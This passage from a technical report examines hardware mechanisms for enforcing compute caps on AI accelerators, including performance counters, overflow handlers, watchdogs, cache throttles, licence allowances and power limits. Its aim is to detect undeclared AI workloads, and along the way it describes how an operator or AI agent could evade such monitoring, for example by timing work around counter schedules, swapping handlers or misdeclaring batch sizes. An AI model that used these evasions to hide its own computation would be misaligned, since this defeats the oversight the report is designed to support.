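Kulp and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, proposed building on the counters that chips already have. According to Ansari's account of their argument, the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe (the connection to the rest of the computer). Manufacturers could add logic that gives each counter a maximum value set by the chip's licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats chip licensing as a future option if the risks of AI development warrant it or the chips' users are less trusted.

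A one-day licence for the assistant, at its cap of 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would allow 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The added logic would signal when the count reached this figure. A 48-bit register that counted 4,096-FLOP instructions would fill more than 15 times before then, so the logic would need a wider register or a record of each return to zero. The licence could also set a low maximum for NVLink traffic, since the declared function needs only two chips.

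Ansari considers reused counters the cheapest way to meter computation and the weakest against an adversary. Manufacturers designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware (a later section covers forged readings). Dedicated circuits would take more work to develop but little space on the chip. Ansari describes one design in which each metering block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

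A third option is to pass the counts to a secure processor beside the accelerator. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo calling for research on such processors, lists performance counters as one of their possible inputs. The processor could compare the measured total with the maximum FLOP expected from the program, and a large excess would suggest that something else was running.

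The memo predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but there were still none for on-chip metering in April 2026. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would then take another 4 years for enough chips to have them.

### Where counts go wrong

Performance counters can overcount useful work, because a matrix instruction does the same amount of arithmetic even if part of the matrix is empty. Suppose the assistant's software processes tokens in blocks of 64, but only 15 requests are in progress, each with one token to process. The software fills the other 49 places with zeros, and the counter records 4.3 times the useful work. With 60 requests in progress, the ratio falls to 1.07.

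This can undermine the cap. If the verifier measured the baseline at a batch size of 15, the counter would read 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the cap would be 9 × 10¹⁴. The operator could then switch to batches of 60, use about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for the same number of tokens, and have ten times the intended headroom. So a baseline measured in executed operations has to specify the batch size, which is unnecessary with the formula based on parameters.

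CPU counters overcount for other reasons. The two Grace events include operations that the processor starts speculatively and the program may not need, and on some CPUs each hardware interrupt adds to the instruction count.

The same request can produce different counts if the serving software groups it with other requests or picks a different kernel. Repeated measurements show how large this variation is, but not whether the counter measures what the verifier thinks it does. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Trippel and colleagues, 2026) compared noisy counter readings with experts' models of how a processor translates memory addresses, and found hardware features that the models had missed, including circuits that merge several address look-ups into one. Arithmetic is simpler to count than address look-ups, but a verifier should still test the counter with programs whose number of operations is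 known. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) shows the general method on real chips, using small test programs to examine features such as the energy that matrix instructions use.

If a chip has too few registers to count all the relevant events at once, monitoring software can alternate between them. It might count 16-bit instructions for one second and 8-bit instructions for the next, then double both results. This works for steady loads, but the assistant's two chips can process a 4,000-token prompt in 0.28 seconds, so the software could count a single prompt twice or miss it. For legitimate traffic, these errors largely cancel over ten minutes. An intruder who knew the schedule could run each kind of instruction only while the software was counting the other, unless the software switched at random times.

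**Counters miss work on units they do not cover.** AMD warns that FLOP counters are not available on all of its Instinct GPUs. When they are available, its "VALU FLOPs" figure counts operations on the general-purpose vector units but not the matrix units, so a cap based on that figure alone would miss most of a language model's work. GPU counters also do not record work on the neighboring CPU, which could run a small undeclared model or a program that directs the GPU's work.

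**Several chips.** Counts from two chips can be added together only if they cover the same period. With ten-second windows, a reading one second late can put up to a tenth of a chip's work in the wrong window, but with ten-minute windows the same delay hardly matters. Separate caps for each chip would avoid the timing problem but would raise false alarms whenever the serving software moved work from one chip to the other. Chips that share a model also sometimes repeat a small calculation instead of sending each other the result, so the counters record the calculation twice while the formula counts it once. The verifier also needs a rule for missing readings, and the safe one is to assume that a chip that stops reporting is running at full speed.

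### The accuracy needed at k = 1.5

A constant error does no harm if the verifier measures the baseline with the same counter that enforces the cap. A counter that always reads 10 percent high inflates both figures equally, and the cap still falls at 1.5 times the true baseline. The harmful errors are those that change between the two measurements. If each measurement can be wrong by a fraction *e* in either direction, the effective multiple lies between

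*k*(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*) and *k*(1 + *e*)/(1 − *e*).

The table applies this to the assistant at full load, with ten-minute windows and the same idealised traffic as before. It shows false alarms at the lowest effective multiple, and its last column shows how fast a hidden 7-billion-parameter model could run at the highest effective multiple.

| Error in each measurement | Effective multiple | False alarms, worst case | Hidden model, worst case |
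|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.44 to 1.56 | practically none | 5,600 tokens/s |
| 5 percent | 1.36 to 1.66 | practically none | 6,600 tokens/s |
| 10 percent | 1.23 to 1.83 | one in eleven weeks | 8,300 tokens/s |
| 20 percent | 1.00 to 2.25 | 70 a day | 12,500 tokens/s |

With no counter error, the hidden model could run at 5,000 tokens per second. An error of 20 percent can use up the whole margin, so ordinary traffic exceeds the cap about half the time. Five percent is a reasonable target, since it increases the capacity for hidden work by about a third and causes almost no false alarms. One-minute windows need a more accurate counter, because an error of 5 percent could raise their false alarms from 9 a day to about 45.

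That target applies to the declared work, but an undeclared job may use instructions that the counter records inaccurately. If the counter recorded only half the operations in 8-bit instructions, the hidden model could run at 10,000 tokens per second. If it missed them all, only the chip's speed would limit the model. The verifier therefore needs a counter for every unit and number format that could do useful AI work, including those the declared function never uses. The permitted count for the unused ones can be close to zero, so even a crude counter would be enough for them.

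## Stopping or slowing the chip when the count is exceeded

A performance counter records how much work a chip has done but does not limit it. To enforce a compute cap, the hardware also has to react when the count reaches the permitted total. Many processors can do this with an overflow interrupt. When a counter passes its maximum, the processor stops its current work and runs a short program called a handler.

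### Budget, overflow and refill

A counter with *w* bits returns to zero after 2ʷ events. To make it overflow after *N* events, software loads it beforehand with

2ʷ − *N*.

The chat assistant's cap of 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s allows 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in ten seconds, or about 513 billion matrix instructions of 4,096 FLOP each. If its two chips shared one 48-bit counter, the cycle would run like this:

1. The handler loads the counter with 2⁴⁸ minus 513 billion and sets a timer for ten seconds.
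2. Each matrix instruction adds one to the counter.
3. If the counter overflows before the ten seconds are up, it raises an interrupt and the handler stops the workload.
4. When the timer runs out, it raises an interrupt of its own. The handler reloads the counter and lets any stopped work continue.

(Fixed periods allow a double burst where two periods meet, which a token bucket avoids.)

Engineers of real-time systems already use this cycle to limit memory traffic. *MemGuard* (Yun, Yao and colleagues, 2013) divides a processor's memory bandwidth among its cores, so that a program on one core cannot slow down those on other cores by flooding the memory with requests. Each core has a counter and a budget of memory transfers for each period, usually one millisecond. When a core has used up its budget, the handler takes its tasks off the schedule until the next period.

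Yun and colleagues tested this on a real four-core Intel processor. A benchmark program lost 53 percent of its speed when it ran beside a program that used memory as heavily as it could. They then reserved 1 gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth for the benchmark and left 0.2 for the other program, which no longer slowed the benchmark down. The budgets total 1.2 gigabytes per second because that was the most the memory could guarantee in the worst case, although its peak was 6.4.

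Strict budgets leave a lot of bandwidth unused. According to OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, MemGuard can achieve near-perfect isolation, but the programs it throttles lose much of their throughput. Yun and colleagues reduced the waste by letting cores lend out budget they did not expect to need and share whatever was left at the end of a period. Over 29 benchmarks, this raised the throughput of a program running in the background by 368 percent and that of the benchmarks by 6 percent. A compute cap can't allow this lending and sharing, because the cap is meant to keep unused capacity away from other work.

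MemGuard already uses a similar cycle, but it counts memory transfers on CPU cores, not FLOP on a GPU. Zuepke, Bastoni and colleagues (2023) found in *MemPol* that with periods of 32 microseconds, MemGuard's interrupts made a memory-intensive program take up to 2.4 times as long. They cite earlier measurements of slowdowns of about 10 percent with periods of around 100 microseconds. With the ten-second periods above, the same interrupts would take a negligible share of the time.

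### Where the handler runs

MemGuard is a module of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so anyone with full administrative rights on the machine can unload it. That is acceptable when programs are only competing for memory, but a compute cap has to hold even against an operator or AI agent with those rights.

The operating system's one advantage is that it tracks which task is running, so it can stop one program and leave the others running. A handler in a hypervisor (the layer beneath the operating system that runs virtual machines) can stop only a whole core. Moving the handler further from the operator's reach therefore usually makes the stop less selective.

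A GPU normally sends its interrupts to a driver on the neighbouring CPU, where the operator could ignore them. A handler in the GPU's own firmware would be harder for the operator to reach, and one on a separate processor would not depend on software running on the capped chip.

MemPol runs on a separate small core on the same chip. This core reads the counters of the four main cores every 6.25 microseconds and halts any core that has exceeded its budget, using circuits Arm provides for debugging. The halted core runs no handler, so its software cannot prevent the halt. Zuepke and colleagues tested this on a real chip and found that reading a core's counters from outside had no measurable effect on the program it was running.

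*ETM²* (Zuepke, Pradhan et al., 2026) instead moves the counting and refilling into each Arm core's tracing circuits. The handler only has to hold the core until the circuits signal that it may continue. This worked on ten of the fifteen boards listed in the paper, but not on the only NVIDIA board, a Jetson AGX Orin, which lacks the necessary interrupt signal. Both designs also need access to debugging hardware that is usually disabled in finished products because it can bypass other security measures.

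A hardware unit can also count requests and enforce the limit without a handler. *BRU*, by Farshchi, Huang and Yun, describes one that sits between a processor's cores and their shared memory. On every clock tick, it resets the counts if the period has ended and holds back further requests from any group of cores that has used up its budget. In a test, the limit was 1,280 megabytes per second, and the program averaged 600 but read its data in short bursts. With a one-millisecond period, the unit never held back a request, even though the bursts reached 7.5 gigabytes per second. With a 200-nanosecond period, it kept the bursts to the limit.

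In a synthesised design, the unit took up less than 0.3 percent of the processor's area, excluding caches. The performance tests ran on a simulator built from reprogrammable chips, so no manufactured processor contains the unit as tested. For a compute cap, a similar unit would hold back matrix instructions instead of memory requests, and an intruder would have no interrupt to switch off.

In a design that uses a handler, the chip would run without a limit if the handler crashed or someone disabled its interrupt. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, a hardware countdown that software has to restart at regular intervals. If the countdown reaches zero, the hardware resets or halts the machine.

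In a capped chip, the handler could restart the watchdog each time it refilled the budget. With a refill every ten seconds and a fifteen-second countdown, disabling the handler would stop the chip within fifteen seconds. But an intruder could replace the handler with a program that restarted the watchdog without checking the count. To prevent this, the watchdog could require a fresh counter reading, signed by the hardware, before each restart.

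### Overshoot

A chip keeps working between the moment its count reaches the cap and the moment it stops. The extra work is

overshoot = rate × delay.

The table gives the overshoot for a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly an H200's 16-bit peak. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The two shortest delays come from Arm processors and are only examples of what hardware can achieve.

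| Delay | Mechanism with about this delay | Overshoot in FLOP | Tokens of the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 microseconds | Interrupt signal in ETM² | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 0.002 |
| 10 microseconds | Polling and halting in MemPol | 10¹⁰ | 0.07 |
| 1 millisecond | A counter read 1,000 times a second | 10¹² | 7 |
| 1 second | Telemetry read once a second | 10¹⁵ | 7,100 |

An overshoot matters less when the budget is larger. The assistant's two chips together can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a one-millisecond delay lets them exceed their ten-second budget by 0.1 percent. A one-second delay lets them use almost twice that budget, but would exceed a ten-minute budget by only 1.6 percent. A compute cap with windows of ten seconds or more therefore doesn't need the microsecond reaction times that real-time engineers aim for.

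Slow reactions also lead to longer stops, because the chip has to pay back the extra work. For a controller that reads the counters at intervals, Zuepke and colleagues calculate the longest stop as

*β*(1 + *δ*)*P*,

where *P* is the interval between readings, *δ* is the delay in stopping as a fraction of *P*, and *β* is the peak rate divided by the permitted rate. Their chip had a *β* of about 8 when they set the permitted rate to the bandwidth its memory could sustain in the worst case. The peak rate of the assistant's chips is 9.4 times its cap. If a controller read their counters once a second and took another half second to stop them, an overshoot could force the assistant to stand idle for 14 seconds.

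A chip can subtract an overshoot from the next period's budget only if its counter keeps running after the cap is reached. MemGuard stops counting at the cap and gives every core a full budget in the next period, so a program could gain a little extra each time. ETM² keeps counting and subtracts the excess from the next budget, so repeated overshoots give an intruder no lasting gain.

The simplest way to stop a GPU would be to let the current kernel finish and refuse to start new ones. The assistant's kernels take a few milliseconds at most, but an intruder could write one that runs for hours. The hardware must therefore be able to interrupt or slow a kernel while it is running.

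### Throttles in the memory system

Ma and Forzani designed four ways to slow a GPU by restricting its fast memory. Three act on the level 2 cache, a store of recently used data from main memory that all the GPU's cores share. The fourth acts on shared memory, a smaller store inside each core. The table shows how much speed the GPU lost in their simulation when they cut a resource to one eighth or, for latency, raised the delay eightfold.

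| Throttle | What it does | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache ways | Stops the chip storing new data in some sections ("ways") of the cache | 80 percent | 3 percent |
| Cache latency | Holds each request to the cache for extra clock cycles | 3 percent | 80 percent |
| Cache response rate | Makes the cache wait between one response and the next | 66 percent | 19 percent |
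| Shared-memory ports | Reduces how many banks of shared memory a core can use at once | 63 percent | 17 percent |

Prefill and decode react differently because they use the cache differently. Prefill reuses the same data many times, so with a smaller cache the chip has to keep refetching that data from main memory. Longer delays hardly affect prefill because the chip has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits. Decode reuses little data and has little arithmetic to fill the wait, so each added delay slows it down.

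A verifier worried about hidden training would probably choose the throttles that slow prefill, because training also multiplies large matrices. The simulation did not include training, however. Added latency would work better against a hidden service that mainly generates text. When Ma and Forzani varied the number of tokens processed together, latency was the effective throttle for small batches and the other three were effective for large ones, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024 tokens. An operator slowed only by latency could therefore recover some throughput by using larger batches, so the verifier has a reason to apply both kinds of throttle.

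The hardware can switch a throttle to a new level in a single clock cycle, but the workload takes longer to settle at its new speed. In prefill, settling took about 5,000 cycles for shared-memory ports, 5,000 to 7,000 for the response rate, and about 80,000 for cache ways at the deepest cut. The cache throttle is slow because data already stored in the closed ways stays usable until other data replaces it. Ma and Forzani equate 80,000 cycles with about 50 milliseconds on an A100 running at 1,410 MHz, but at that clock speed 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds, roughly a thousandth of their figure. The other two throttles settle within about 5 microseconds.

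All these figures come from a simulated A100, and no one has built the throttles into a GPU. Intel's processors have similar controls for their caches and memory traffic. Sohal, Bechtel and colleagues (2022) tested these controls on two generations of real chips and found them promising for dividing up cache ways but much less so for limiting memory bandwidth. A throttle that works well in simulation may therefore be less reliable on a finished chip.

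The throttles also do not hold a chip to a chosen number of FLOP per second. If prefill ran at the full peak of the assistant's two H200s and lost 80 percent of its speed, it would still do about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, nearly twice the cap. Combining throttles might not bring the speed under the cap, because most pairs slowed the simulated workload by less than expected from their separate effects. A controller could instead alternate between throttling the chip and halting it, reading the counter to decide how long each should last.

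Ma and Forzani rely on an outside trigger to start throttling. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes how a chip could receive one. A trusted monitor sends a 64-byte message, and the chip checks that it is genuine and not a repeat of an old one, then disables or slows its computation. The check takes about 1,376 cycles, or one microsecond at the A100's clock speed. Forzani verified the circuit in detailed hardware designs for two small GPUs. In a capped chip, the counter's overflow signal could serve as the trigger instead, and it would not have to cross a network.

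### Allowances that run out

Limits of this kind let the chip run until something stops it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes a chip that works only while it has permission. In this design, which Ansari also describes, thousands of small circuits called security blocks each halt part of the chip when their allowance runs out. Each block controls an essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

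A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To refill it, the block generates a random number and sends it to an authority, usually through the chip's owner. The authority returns a licence signed for that number, so no one can reuse an old licence. Once the block has checked the signature, it adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one.

A chip can be designed to need regular licences to keep running, which Petrie calls a "deadman's switch". Like a watchdog timer, it stops the chip when an expected signal doesn't arrive. It would therefore work even on a stolen chip in a shielded building, which an off signal might never reach.

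If the authority sets the allowance from the declared function, the allowance acts as a cumulative cap. At its declared load, the assistant would take 36 hours to use up its one-day allowance of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while a hidden job that ran both chips at their peak would use it up in about two and a half hours. The verifier would then know from an early request for a new licence that use had exceeded the declared level.

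The design would need changes for this purpose. Under Petrie's rules, a new licence adds to any unused allowance, so a service that used half its allowance every day for a month would have saved up enough for a large undeclared job. The authority could prevent this by setting a maximum balance. Each block also counts only its own operations. If one chip held 10,000 blocks, an even share of its half of the daily total would be about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per block, but real workloads use some parts of a chip more than others. The busiest block would use up its allowance first and make the whole computation faulty, so it would need more than an even share.

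Petrie also considers what happens if honest users can't get a licence. A broken network connection would eventually stop every chip that depended on it. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and planning other ways to deliver new ones, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again. Restarts are a smaller but more common problem, because the allowance resets to zero when the power is cut and the operator needs a new licence before the service can resume.

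### Logging, slowing or halting

When the assistant reaches its cap, the hardware can record the event and let the work continue, slow the chip, or stop it. The right choice depends on how likely a false alarm is and how much an undeclared job could do before someone investigates.

Logging does the least harm when the alarm is false, but it doesn't limit the chips' compute by itself. At full declared load, the assistant leaves about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of its chips' peak unused. A hidden job that used all of it for a day, while the verifier investigated the first log entry, could train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3.8 billion tokens. An enforced cap would limit the job to about 144 million tokens. Logging could be enough where such a job would do little harm, or during a trial period while the verifier is still adjusting k.

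When a false alarm halts the chips, the length of the stop matters more than the number of alarms. With k at 1.5 and one-minute windows, the idealised traffic used earlier gives nine false alarms a day. If the handler stops the chips only until the next minute begins, the assistant loses less than nine minutes a day. If it keeps them stopped for an hour each time while the verifier investigates, the service is down for more than a third of the day. Ten-minute windows would remove nearly all of these alarms, but not alarms caused by a surge of users.

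A severe slowdown is almost as disruptive as a stop. If a throttle cuts the assistant from 1,000 tokens per second to 200 for ten minutes, unanswered requests build up to 480,000 tokens of work. Once the throttle is lifted, the cap leaves room for 500 tokens per second beyond the normal load, so clearing the backlog takes 16 minutes. Clearing the backlog from a complete ten-minute stop would take 20 minutes.

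One advantage of slowing is that it can target one kind of program when several share a chip. Ma and Forzani applied their throttles to six GPU programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics workloads. All six slowed far less than the targeted language model, except that the shared-memory throttle also affected one scientific program that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off some of the GPU's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program. But if the hidden job is another language model, the throttle slows it and the declared one alike.

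An automatic stop also lets outsiders shut the service down by sending the assistant enough long prompts to push it to its cap. That may be tolerable for a chat service, but if the system helps to run a hospital or a power grid, a false stop could do more damage than the undeclared work it was meant to prevent. The operator of such a system would need a backup that did not depend on the capped chips.

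A sensible rule for the assistant would be to hold work at the capped rate as soon as the budget runs out, and to log each time this happens. A single false alarm would then make users wait only briefly, and a hidden job could use no more than the headroom. The hardware would halt the chips only if the counter stopped reporting or the watchdog timer expired, since ordinary traffic causes neither. If the assistant stayed at its cap for several consecutive windows, the verifier could ask the operator for an explanation before deciding whether to stop it.

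## Limiting power with firmware caps and fuses

A chip needs current to compute, so limiting its power supply also limits how much it can compute. Enforcing such a limit doesn't require counting operations, and some versions don't require software either. Converting watts into FLOP is difficult, however, because the same power can support very different amounts of arithmetic.

### From the rack to the chip

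In a typical AI server, the rack's power supply turns mains electricity into direct current at about 48 volts. Converters lower the voltage, often to 12 volts first, and regulators beside the chip bring it down to a little under 1 volt. Since power is voltage times current, the current rises at each step. The table shows the current at each step for a GPU drawing 700 watts, the H200's rated power, ignoring conversion losses.

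| Point on the path | Voltage | Current | Limit that can sit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack supply to server | 48 V | 15 A | Melting or electronic fuse |
| Board to the GPU's regulators | 12 V | 58 A | Melting or electronic fuse, or the sensor for a firmware power cap |
| Regulators to the chip | 0.8 V | 875 A | The regulators' own current limit |

A separate fuse would be impractical at the last point, because even a tenth of a milliohm of added resistance would waste 77 watts as heat. The drawback of a fuse near the rack supply is that it carries the current for everything in the server. If the server holds eight such GPUs, an extra 50 watts on one of them adds less than 1 percent to the total.

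Chip makers also use the word "eFuse" for a microscopic link inside a chip that they can blow once to store a bit. These links do not limit the supply current. According to Ansari, the H100's security keys are fused onto the chip at manufacture, and some proposed designs would blow links to disable a chip permanently after tampering. A manufacturer could store a power limit this way, but another circuit would have to enforce it.

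### Firmware power caps

A firmware power cap is a control loop. A sensor measures the current, usually from the small voltage across a resistor of known value, and the firmware averages the power over a short period. If the average is above the cap, the firmware lowers the chip's clock speed and usually its voltage. If the average is below the cap, it raises them again. Under a heavy load, the chip settles at the fastest clock speed that keeps its average power within the cap.

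Intel CPUs can limit their power with RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). It usually applies two limits at once, like two token buckets, with a lower limit on average power over several seconds and a higher one on brief peaks. RAPL does not cover a separate GPU, but in a capped system it could limit undeclared work on the neighbouring CPU, which the GPU's counters do not record.

Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, tested H100s and H200s at power caps from 200 to 700 watts. When the GPUs multiplied large matrices, they drew almost exactly the power each cap allowed. But between 500 and 700 watts, each extra 100 watts raised throughput by about 10 percent. Lowering the cap from 700 to 500 watts therefore cuts power by 29 percent but throughput by only about 17 percent.

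The loop can also fail to hold its limit. When running a program that mainly moved data to and from memory, the H200 drew about 250 watts under a 200-watt cap. The firmware had already lowered the cores to their slowest clock speed, 345 MHz, and the memory clock stayed fixed at every cap, so the firmware had no clock left to lower.

A chip can also exceed its power cap briefly. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that NVIDIA's B200, capped at 1,000 watts, drew about 1,100 watts for a few hundred milliseconds when it went from idle to full load. Kernels ran 13 to 21 percent faster during these peaks. Such peaks would make little difference to a limit averaged over ten minutes.

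*Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the power readings from NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool were off by roughly 5 percent in either direction, mainly because the sensing resistors vary. On an H100, each reading is an average over 25 milliseconds or one second, depending on the option the user selects.

### Current limits and fuses

The regulators beside the chip have current limits to protect their own parts. These limits act within microseconds, and designers set them above the highest current the chip should ever draw. If a lower limit held back current the chip needed, the voltage would sag, and the chip could make errors or crash instead of slowing down in an orderly way. Some regulators signal the chip before this happens so that it can lower its clock, but then the control loop limits the power, not the regulator.

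An electronic fuse is a transistor in the supply line with a circuit that measures the current through it. When the current passes a set threshold, the circuit limits it or switches the transistor off. The fuse can react to a short circuit within microseconds and tolerate smaller overloads for a set time. After switching off, it either tries to turn back on by itself or stays off until someone resets it, depending on the design.

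Even a fuse with a fairly sharp threshold can trip during normal AI work, because the power draw has sharp peaks. Suppose one of the chat assistant's chips averages 200 watts and reaches 700 while it processes a long prompt. A fuse set at 1.5 times the average current would cut the power at the first such prompt. Delaying the trip by half a second would allow a single 4,000-token prompt, which takes at least 0.28 seconds to process, but not several in a row. Each trip would erase the GPU's memory, so the service would have to reload its 140 gigabytes of weights.

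A melting fuse is even less suitable. It contains a thin conductor that heats up with the square of the current. Its time-current curve shows how long it takes to melt at each level of overload. In a severe overload the heat has no time to escape, and the conductor melts once

*I*²*t*

reaches a fixed value, where *I* is the current and *t* is the time. A fuse with a value of 100 ampere-squared seconds melts in about 10 milliseconds at 100 amps. At a small overload, most of the heat escapes, so melting can take minutes or hours, or never happen.

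UL 248-14, a North American standard for small fuses, allows a fuse up to an hour to open at 135 percent of its rated current and up to two minutes at 200 percent. Engineers commonly choose a fuse whose normal load is no more than 75 percent of its rating, so that it doesn't blow without a fault. If the normal load is 75 percent, a load of 1.5 times normal is 113 percent of the rating, and the fuse may carry it for hours. The fuse is only required to open within an hour at 1.8 times the normal load, and within two minutes at 2.7 times. This is adequate for a short circuit, where the current can be many times normal, but much too coarse for a compute cap with k at 1.5.

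### Converting power into operations

A chip uses energy when its wires switch between 0 and 1. Charging a wire of capacitance *C* to voltage *V* and discharging it again takes *CV*² from the supply. If a fraction *α* of the chip's total capacitance goes through this cycle on each clock tick, and there are *f* ticks per second, the dynamic power is

*αCV*²*f*.

The chip also draws some power, *P*₀, even when it is idle. If it performs *n* operations per tick, its rate is *R* = *nf*, and its total power is

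*P* = *P*₀ + *eR*, where *e* = *αCV*²/*n*

is the energy per operation. Solving for the rate gives *R* = (*P* − *P*₀)/*e*.

Extra power brings diminishing returns because the energy of each operation rises with the square of the voltage. Near a chip's top speed, a faster clock needs a higher voltage, and a 10 percent increase in voltage raises the energy of every operation by 21 percent.

Idle power can account for most of the power a GPU draws under a light load. *FCDC* (2026) measured about 70 watts on an idle A40, a GPU rated at 300 watts. Processing prompts on it used 20 to 1,800 times the energy predicted by a model based only on FLOP and memory traffic, mostly because that model left out the power the GPU draws regardless of its work.

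A power cap is easy to convert into a computing rate for a chip that does almost nothing but arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that a B200 used 403.4 millijoules to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in an 8-bit floating-point format. The multiplication takes 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP, so the chip used 0.37 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP, including idle power. At its cap of 1,000 watts, the B200 can repeat the multiplication about 2,480 times per second, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

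The assistant is harder to convert because it spends much of its energy on moving data. Its power needs a separate term for memory:

*P* = *P*₀ + *e*₁*F* + *e*₂*B*,

where *F* is the number of FLOP per second and *B* is the number of bytes read from memory per second. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* uses 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit FLOP and 11.68 per bit of memory traffic for the H100, or about 93 per byte. The table applies these values to the assistant's two H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but different memory. It assumes 100 watts of idle power per chip and leaves out attention.

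| Power for both chips at 1,000 tokens/s | Batch of 15 | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 200 W | 200 W |
| Arithmetic | 73 W | 73 W |
| Reading the weights | 870 W | 130 W |
| Total | about 1,140 W | about 400 W |
| Added by arithmetic that fills the headroom | 36 W | 36 W |

The estimate of about 570 watts per chip for the smaller batch is close to the measurement by Ujeniya and colleagues, who found that an H200 needed at least 550 watts to reach its full memory speed.

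Raising the arithmetic from the baseline to the cap adds 36 watts, or 3 percent of the total at a batch of 15 and 9 percent at a batch of 100. The 3 percent increase is smaller than the sensor's error. A power limit of 1.5 times the total at a batch of 15 would be 1,710 watts, which is above the two chips' combined rating of 1,400 watts, so the limit would have no effect.

At a batch of 100, a limit of 1.5 times the total would leave about 200 watts to spare. That could power 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of undeclared arithmetic, or 2.8 times the baseline, although the intended headroom is only half the baseline. The operator could gain far more by declaring a batch of 15 and running one of 100. Even if the limit allowed no margin, this would free about 740 watts, enough for undeclared arithmetic at ten times the baseline. These figures are upper estimates because an undeclared job would use some of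 the power for its own memory traffic.

### What changes the work done per joule

The type of arithmetic can affect the number of operations per joule as much as batch size does. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses published measurements for the A100 in which a 16-bit FLOP takes 0.70 picojoules in the matrix units and 12.97 in the general-purpose vector units. A hidden job confined to the vector units would therefore need about 18.5 times as much power to perform operations at the same rate as one using the matrix units.

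Changing the number format can raise a chip's power draw while lowering the energy it uses for the same work. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested a method that imitates 32-bit matrix multiplication with several 16-bit multiplications. On an NVIDIA GB200, the method drew more power than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but finished in less than half the time, and it did about 40 percent more useful work per joule for large matrices. Measured only in watts, the more efficient method would look like the heavier load.

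Storing a model's weights in fewer bits can reduce a GPU's power draw. On the A40 in *FCDC*, a 7-billion-parameter model drew 250 to 269 watts while generating text with 16-bit weights and 168 to 178 watts with 4-bit weights. If an operator made this change and the power limit stayed the same, about 80 watts would be available for other work.

Power also depends on the numbers being multiplied, because wires use energy when their values change. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100 and saw its power vary by up to 67 percent with the values in the matrices. A FLOP on the zeros that fill out a partly empty matrix uses 0.37 picojoules, about half the normal energy, according to the figures in *TokenJoule*.

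*ZYFA* (2026) found a similar effect on the clock of AMD's MI355X, which ran at 2.34 GHz when the numbers stayed constant and at 1.91 to 1.97 GHz when they were random. The board stayed below its 1,400-watt cap, so something else was slowing the chip, possibly a current or voltage limit closer to the chip. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the values shortened some matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's B300 by 16 to 39 percent, but did not establish why. A verifier should therefore measure a power baseline with the declared model's real weights and realistic prompts, not with test data.

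**Memory traffic and software.** Jobs that take the same time can use very different amounts of energy. Karfakis and colleagues compared A100 runs and found that energy use differed by up to 6.6 times between runs whose durations matched within 10 percent. Better software can also get more work out of the same power. Liu and colleagues rearranged a matrix multiplication on the B200 to move less data, and it ran 5 percent faster than the best version in NVIDIA's library under the same power cap.

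The clock speed a cap permits also depends on the workload. Tao and colleagues ran B300s at their power limit on very large matrices of different shapes. As the shape changed, the median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput fell from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion FLOP/s. *CompPow* (2026) found that matrix multiplication could reach a GPU's power limit and force its clock down, while an operation in which GPUs exchange data did not.

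Temperature has a smaller effect. A hot chip leaks more current through transistors that are switched off, so less of a fixed power limit is left for computation. Liu and colleagues also found that NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 switches between two voltage settings as its temperature changes. Chips of the same model differ too. One of the H200s that Ujeniya and colleagues tested consistently used about 10 percent more memory power than the others.

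Even among the heavy matrix kernels that Liu and colleagues tested on the B200, assuming a fixed energy per FLOP gave an average error of 5.9 percent and a worst error of 25 percent. Their full model reduced the average error to 0.69 percent, but it needs performance-counter data, such as the number of bytes moved between parts of the chip. A verifier who could trust those counters would not need to infer FLOP from power.

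### Power as an outer limit

A power limit can still put a ceiling on computation if the verifier assumes that all the power above idle goes to the cheapest useful arithmetic:

maximum rate = (power limit − *P*₀) / lowest energy per operation.

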